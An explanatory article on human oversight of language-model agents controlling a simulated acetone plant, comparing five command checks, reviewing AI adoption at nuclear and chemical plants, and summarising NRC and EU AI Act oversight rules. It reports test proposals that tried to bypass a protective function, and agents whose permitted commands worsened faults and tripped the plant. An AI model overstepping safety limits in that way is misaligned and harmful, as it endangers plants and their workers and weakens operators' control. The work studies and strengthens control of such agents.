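Suppose a missed command leads to a plant stop that costs $20,000. Starting a spare pump by mistake might cost $500, so the program should act if the command has more than about a 2% chance of being right. Venting the reactor by mistake might cost $100,000, which raises the threshold to 83%. The same program should therefore start the pump unless an operator vetoes it, but wait for an operator's approval before venting the reactor.

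Fixed limits require the least attention from the operator, who agrees to them beforehand. But a limit on each command does not limit the total effect of repeated commands. A program that may lower the feed by 5% at a time can halve it within an hour. A command within its limit can also be wrong for the current fault.

The safety instrumented system operates beneath all three arrangements. In the simulated acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, the agent can change a controller's target, but the protective system can override the resulting command before it reaches the equipment. The agent cannot alter the trip limits or bypass a shutdown.

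This protects the equipment but doesn't make the agent's mistakes harmless. Suppose a protective function fails in one of every 100 demands. If the plant needs the function once in ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. If the agent's mistakes push the column to its limit once a year, it will fail about once in 100 years. Engineers therefore need a way to check the agent's commands before the plant receives them.

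### How the agent works

Vyas and Mercangöz used their plant to compare five such checks. Their agent works in six steps:

1. It monitors 42 measurements and controller outputs with principal component analysis.
2. It ranks possible faults from a catalogue. A set of fixed rules put a true fault first in 14 of the 20 test scenarios and among the top three in all of them.
3. It looks up related equipment, alarms, interlocks and possible actions in a knowledge graph with 680 entries and 1,157 links.
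4. It writes a short brief with the suspected fault, the aim and the available actions.
5. A language model turns the brief into a plan of up to three commands, with reasons.
6. Software confirms that the commands exist and are in range, and then applies the check under test. If the plan fails, the model gets the reasons and can try again, up to four attempts in all.

The model can change the target of any of the eight controllers, change the feed rate, start a spare pump or operate auxiliary equipment such as the reactor's emergency cooling. It can also take no action.

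Ten of the 20 scenarios involve one fault, such as a failed pump, a stuck heater or a leaking drum, and the other ten combine two or three. In the scenarios where the plant would trip if left alone, the faults last at least ten minutes past the time of that trip, so an agent cannot succeed just by waiting.

### Five ways to check a command

The baseline checks only the format and range of the commands. In a second method, the same language model judges in a separate call whether the plan fits the suspected fault and avoids the protective limits, using only written descriptions.

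A third method runs each plan for 30 simulated minutes on a digital twin, a copy of the plant model. If a plan restores normal operation, the method sends it. Otherwise, it sends the best plan, provided that plan is better than doing nothing.

The fourth method applies fixed rules to a form that the language model fills in for each command. The rules check whether the form is complete, whether the measurements it cites appear in a trusted log, whether it names the hazard, and whether the agent has the authority to act and has followed the procedure. They don't predict what the command will do. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals, including four attempts to bypass a protective function.

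The fifth method adds a 30-minute projection to these rules. It measures how much of the safety margin remains for each variable. For an upper limit,

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

For the column's pressure, the margin m is 1 at the normal 1.0 bar and 0 at the 1.35-bar trip. Suppose pressure is the variable closest to its limit. Doing nothing would take it to 1.14 bar, where m is 0.6, and a proposed plan would take it to 1.245 bar, where m is 0.3. The method rejects the plan because it would make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would, even though the column would not trip. It also rejects any plan that crosses a protective limit.

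### What the checks changed

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops for four language models. Each model made decisions only when a fault appeared or when an important new alarm or pump failure followed. Figures with a B give the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
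| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and projection | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The first three models had 5 to 8 stops with checked commands and seven each with no check, down from 18. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having an agent that could take simple steps such as starting a spare pump. In each of seven scenarios, four with a failed condenser and three with a leaking reflux drum, most combinations of model and check were unsuccessful.

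The checks mattered more for Llama, the smallest model. Fixed rules cut its stops from 13 to 7, but probably not by blocking bad commands, since the unchecked model issued no command at all in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. With the rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form and the feedback on rejected plans may have steered the model towards a usable command, but they could not separate this effect from differences in how the versions planned.

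The judge raised Llama's stops to 15. A model that misinterprets a fault when writing a plan is likely to misinterpret it again when reviewing the plan.

In an earlier series of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as it detected a fault. It had nine stops without a check, 11 with the judge, five with either the digital twin or the fixed rules, and six with rules and projection. The checks may have helped more in this series because frequent decisions give an agent more chances to do damage. However, the two series also used different methods of diagnosis and feedback, which could have affected the results.

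### Permitted commands that did harm

In one scenario from this earlier series, a permitted command made a fault worse. The reflux drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum level. The level controller then drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. The digital twin led to a better plan, with a lower feed rate and a higher target for the top temperature. This reduced the demand for reflux and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

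In another scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost capacity. The unchecked agent cut the feed repeatedly and changed the pressure target. The plant kept running through the fault but tripped afterwards on low drum level. An operator approving the cuts one at a time might have found each one reasonable. An approval screen would have to show the combined effect of the changes so far to make the danger visible.

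More information did not reliably improve the agent's choices. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six failed scenarios, adding descriptions of the control loops or the process, or an operating manual. In several trials the models still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

### Why no single command saved the column

In each of the four scenarios with a failed condenser, no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz tested was enough. The flows through the column may explain this.

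In normal operation, about 153 kilomoles of vapour condense in the column each hour, of which 80 return as reflux and 73 leave as product. With the cooling valve fully open, the failed condenser can condense only about 51. The drum-level controller reduces the product flow as the level falls, but even with no product leaving, the reflux removes 29 kilomoles an hour more than the drum receives. About 102 kilomoles an hour of uncondensed vapour also raise the pressure.

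| Single action | Effect | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start a spare pump | Restores the reflux if its pump has failed too | The condenser still lacks cooling |
| Reduce the feed | Leaves less to boil, after a lag | The drum empties in the meantime |
| Lower the target for the bottom temperature | Cuts the steam, so less vapour rises | The reflux still drains the drum |
| Raise the target for the top temperature | Cuts the reflux | Too much vapour still reaches the condenser |
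| Vent or cool the reactor | Changes conditions in the reactor | The column gets little direct relief |

Limits that prevent an agent from doing harm may also prevent it from fixing a problem. In these scenarios, the column needs less steam and less reflux at the same time. The agents could combine up to three commands, but most of them failed here too. They could change only the controllers' targets, within fixed ranges, and could not directly control steam or reflux. An operator who switched both controllers to manual could cut steam and reflux further, though nobody tested whether that would save the column.

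This leaves an operator who has to approve or refuse a single action without a good choice. If the program proposes cutting the steam, the drum runs dry if the operator approves, and the column trips if the operator refuses. The operator's time would be better spent on a combined plan or an orderly shutdown. In the simulator test, the procedure for choosing among the actions referred all four cases upwards instead of recommending an action. An approval screen needs the same option, and should state plainly that no single action the program tried keeps the column running.

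An action that only delays the trip may still be worth approving. In the simulation, the cooling came back ten minutes after the untended plant would have tripped, so delaying the trip by slightly more than that might have been enough. The digital twin can send such a plan if it improves on doing nothing. The rules with projection reject it if the column would still trip within 30 minutes, even if the column would trip sooner without it. Which method is better depends on whether someone is about to restore the cooling, which perhaps only the operator knows.

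### Limits of the experiment

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state. A model of a real plant would contain errors, and the plant's sensors might be faulty, so the projections would be less accurate.

The simulation also paused while the agent was deciding. With the digital twin, Mistral averaged 405 seconds per decision. If the reflux pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after about 414 seconds, so in real time an average decision would have left about nine seconds to start the spare. GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds with the fixed rules, which would be fast enough, but 118 seconds with the twin.

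Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. About 90% of the plant's simulated losses without an agent came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the financial savings mostly reflect the number of stops avoided. All four models were small and well below the best available in late 2026. A stronger model might find better combinations of commands, but it could not restore the condenser's lost cooling capacity.

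No human operator took part, so the results cannot show how often a person would catch a harmful command, refuse a useful one or miss a countdown. The scenarios and software are public, and researchers could use them to test operators under approval and veto, though such a test would have to run in real time.

### What plants now allow

In American nuclear power stations, the new language-model tools mostly handle documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies and released in August 2026. It answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and finds past events at other plants that resemble the user's problem. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried it during a six-month pilot.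 Atomic Canyon also sells a product that connects to a station's own procedures and maintenance records.

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year, and that most have done so. According to the same report, NIVA and the products of a rival company, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". In IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, Atomic Canyon chief executive Trey Lauderdale expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time.

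A document assistant that retrieves the wrong precedent can still mislead a crew, and this risk will grow as the tools move closer to live problems. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to start a pilot before the end of 2026. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to operator training simulators, where a mistake cannot damage a reactor.

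Tools that advise on live operations, such as TenneT's GridOptions, are one step closer to control, but the operators still make the decisions.

Automatic control of reactor power is still experimental in the United States. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the country. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, writes that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are working on AI for reactor control at national laboratories.

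Chemical and gas companies have gone further and let AI control working units. In 2022 the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning program had run a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the program for regular use the following year. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that AI controllers were running at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

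These are the companies' own accounts, not independent evaluations. The programs also do a different job from the agent in the simulated acetone plant. They continuously adjust the process towards goals people have set, and are closer to an advanced automatic controller than to an operator who diagnoses a fault and decides whether to shut down. Their success is good evidence that a learned program can keep a column steady, but weak evidence that it could handle a failed condenser.

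### What nuclear regulators expect

In 2025, American licence conditions allowed only licensed operators to manipulate the controls of a power reactor. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power could be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. A language-model agent cannot hold such a licence, so these conditions favoured having it advise operators and seek their approval over letting it act independently.

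The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI classifies systems by who makes the decision. At the lower levels, AI provides insight or makes recommendations that a person examines and carries out. At the next level, the machine decides and acts under human supervision, and at the highest it does so without human intervention. The NRC expects regulatory scrutiny to increase with autonomy. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint advice in which they consider a system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. On that reasoning, a program that starts a spare pump in a cooling-water building needs less supporting evidence than one that moves control rods.

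### Human oversight under EU law

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people in charge should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They should also be able to disregard its output, override it, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control.

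One group of high-risk systems consists of safety components in critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains the three conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026:

1. The developer intends the system to be a safety component.
2. The system helps to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
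3. A national authority has designated the organisation that uses it as a critical entity.

A power station can meet all three. Refineries and chemical works are not themselves on the list, so the same diagnostic program could be high-risk at a power station but not at a refinery. A system built into a regulated product can still be high-risk on separate grounds.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used only for matters unrelated to safety, such as user assistance, optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Under the recitals in the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament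 and of the Council* (2026), the provider determines the system's intended purpose.

An agent that tries to keep a plant running, with an independent safety instrumented system beneath it, is a borderline case for the high-risk class. Its developer could describe it as a tool for protecting production. The draft guidelines partly support this description, because they exclude a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines where the existing safety systems still work independently. But they include a system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data to monitor critical functions such as shutdown procedures. If an agent's wrong command could endanger people despite the protective system, calling the agent an optimiser would not take it out of the high-risk class.

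Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so adding an approval button would not change its classification. Human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification.

These duties do not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The postponement gives companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although McCann FitzGerald notes that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A plant that installs an agent in 2027 and doesn't significantly redesign it could therefore run it for years without meeting the new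 oversight requirements.

The stop button needs care in a process plant because stopping the agent does not stop the process. Suppose the agent has cut the steam to the column and is about to cut the reflux when the operator interrupts it. The drum keeps emptying, and the operator takes over a half-finished plan. Designers have to decide in advance whether an interruption should freeze the current settings, restore the previous ones or begin a shutdown, and the display has to show which commands the agent has already carried out.

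The law also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the provider can warn operators in a manual not to accept commands automatically, but the plant decides how many approval requests reach one person during a flood of alarms and how long that person has to answer each one.
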